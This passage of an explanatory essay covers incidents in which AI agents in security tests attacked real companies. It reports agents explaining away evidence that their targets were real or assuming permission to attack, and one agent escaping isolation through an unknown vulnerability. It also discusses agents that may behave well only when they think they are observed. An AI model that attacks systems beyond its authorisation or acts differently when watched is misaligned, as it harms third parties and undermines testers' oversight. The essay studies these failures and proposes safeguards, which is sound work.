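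Taraz and colleagues mention an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute that describes a similar pattern. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

In the two runs where Opus 4.7 gave a reason, it made a different mistake. It no longer believed the organisation was simulated, but it assumed it had permission to attack. Anthropic's analysis applies this explanation to every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, although its account of the incident describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

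Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is reasonable for the first contact with real systems, since the prompt had given the models false information. It is less convincing for the runs that continued after the model had recognised a real organisation. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

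Google's account gives weaker evidence of confusion. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the fictional target shared a name with a real company and that the test environment had an unintended internet connection. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google says the model stopped each time it realised it had reached real companies and not simulated targets. This implies that the model had earlier taken them for simulated, but Google hasn't said so outright in its published remarks.

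Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta incident to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Meta's spokesperson also blamed the configuration in a statement quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026). Neither source reports whether the model took its target to be simulated, so the case provides no evidence either way.

### Acting as if the setting were real

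An agent that can't tell whether a setting is real can still decide what to do. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that it is real. An action would do 1,000 units of harm if the setting is real and bring a gain of 10 if it isn't:

expected harm = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

expected gain = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

The agent should therefore act as if the setting were real and leave the action alone, even though it is 95% sure that nothing is at stake. More generally, with a gain G and a harm H, the action is worth taking only if the chance that the setting is real is below G/(G + H). With a gain of 10, the limits are:

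| Harm if the setting is real | Take the action only if the chance that it is real is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

The rule restricts only damaging actions, so the agent can still experiment with harmless ones. It also helps the agent decide when to ask whether a setting is real. If asking lowers the payoff by 1 and the answer is reliable, asking first yields 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −40.5 for going ahead without asking. If the answer sometimes wrongly describes a real setting as simulated, asking is still better than doing nothing as long as at least 83% of real settings are correctly identified.

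That condition isn't trivial, because in Anthropic's tests the people in charge also believed there was no internet connection. They would have had to inspect the connection to answer correctly.

A Claude Sonnet 5 agent in Habdank's habitat applied much the same rule without any numbers. It wrote that it didn't need to know whether the crew were real or simulated, because "the board reads the same either way", and it kept life support running.

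### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented. Anthropic's review gives one possible estimate of 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the rule's result depends on the size of the harm, which nobody knows. If the harm is 1,000, the expected harm is 0.04 and the agent should go ahead under the rule. If the harm is 1,000,000, the expected harm is 43 and the agent should hold back.

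The average rate also doesn't account for what the agent has seen. An agent that reaches the internet after being told it can't has strong evidence that something is wrong. That discovery would raise the chance of a real setting from 1 in 23,500 to the 1% limit if it were about 235 times as likely in a misconnected test as in a properly isolated one. It could well be, but realistic tests may include imitation websites, which would weaken the evidence.

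The objection is a reason not to let an agent work out the odds during a task, especially since Mythos 5's reasoning led it to the wrong answer. A designer can avoid the calculation for the most damaging actions by requiring confirmed permission, however sure the agent is that they are harmless.

Another objection is that some tests need drastic actions. If a model refuses to attack anything in a security test, its developer can't measure how dangerous it could be. A robot that never makes a fatal push in a practice room may not learn why the push is fatal. But an agent can act as if a setting were real and still take some drastic actions. Human security testers attack real systems with the owner's permission, within agreed limits. An agent can follow the same limits in a simulation, so acting as if the simulation were real blocks only what would be unacceptable even in an authorised test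 on real systems. This does make some tests less informative, since a developer may want to know what a model would do without limits, and the safety of such a test depends entirely on isolation.

The rule also assumes that the agent behaves better when it believes the setting is real. An agent might instead behave well only when it suspects somebody is watching. Telling this agent to treat every setting as real could make it behave worse, and its test results would make it look safer than it is. An agent that is reckless only in tests would look more dangerous than it would be in use. The agents in the simulated company were no more honest when they suspected the situation was constructed, but one scenario can't rule out that agents behave better under suspicion elsewhere.

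### Isolation, permission and training

If a test has no path to real systems, an agent can't harm them, whatever it believes. The incidents show that developers have to verify this isolation instead of assuming it. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but the company found them only in July, when it reviewed its records. It says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even correctly configured isolation can fail against a capable agent. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, and it offers no protection once an agent is deployed.

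Explicit authorisation lets an agent ask whether it is allowed to act on a system rather than whether the system is real, and the first question is often easier to answer. Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden information. The company thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems it could attack. Nobody has tested this, but a clear list would at least have contradicted Opus 4.7's assumption that the real organisation was part of the exercise.

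The list should identify systems by something more precise than a company name, since a real company may have the same name. It should also tell the agent to stop and report if it can reach anything else. A prompt that only says "there is no internet access" doesn't give that instruction, and if the statement is false, it makes the agent more likely to explain away evidence of a real connection. Where possible, the surrounding software should enforce the list, because a model may misread it or find a reason not to follow it. The people who write the list can also make mistakes, so the list works best when someone else checks that the environment is isolated. In Anthropic's case, the same misunderstanding left the connection open and made the prompt false.

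Training an agent to behave the same way in real and simulated settings could help where isolation and authorisation fail. It is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at agents that behave well only when they think they are being observed. Anthropic plans more training after Mythos 5's behaviour, and the research model that stopped by itself is an example of how agents should behave after such training.

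The results are hard to verify because any experiment that checks them is also a test that the agent may recognise. Developers can remove cues such as frozen clocks, but agents may still notice others without mentioning them. Comparing tests with records of ordinary use can reveal some differences, but ordinary use seldom includes the damaging choices that matter most. Until developers can better measure whether agents behave the same way in both settings, they have more reason to rely on isolation and enforced limits for dangerous tests than on an agent's promise to behave consistently.
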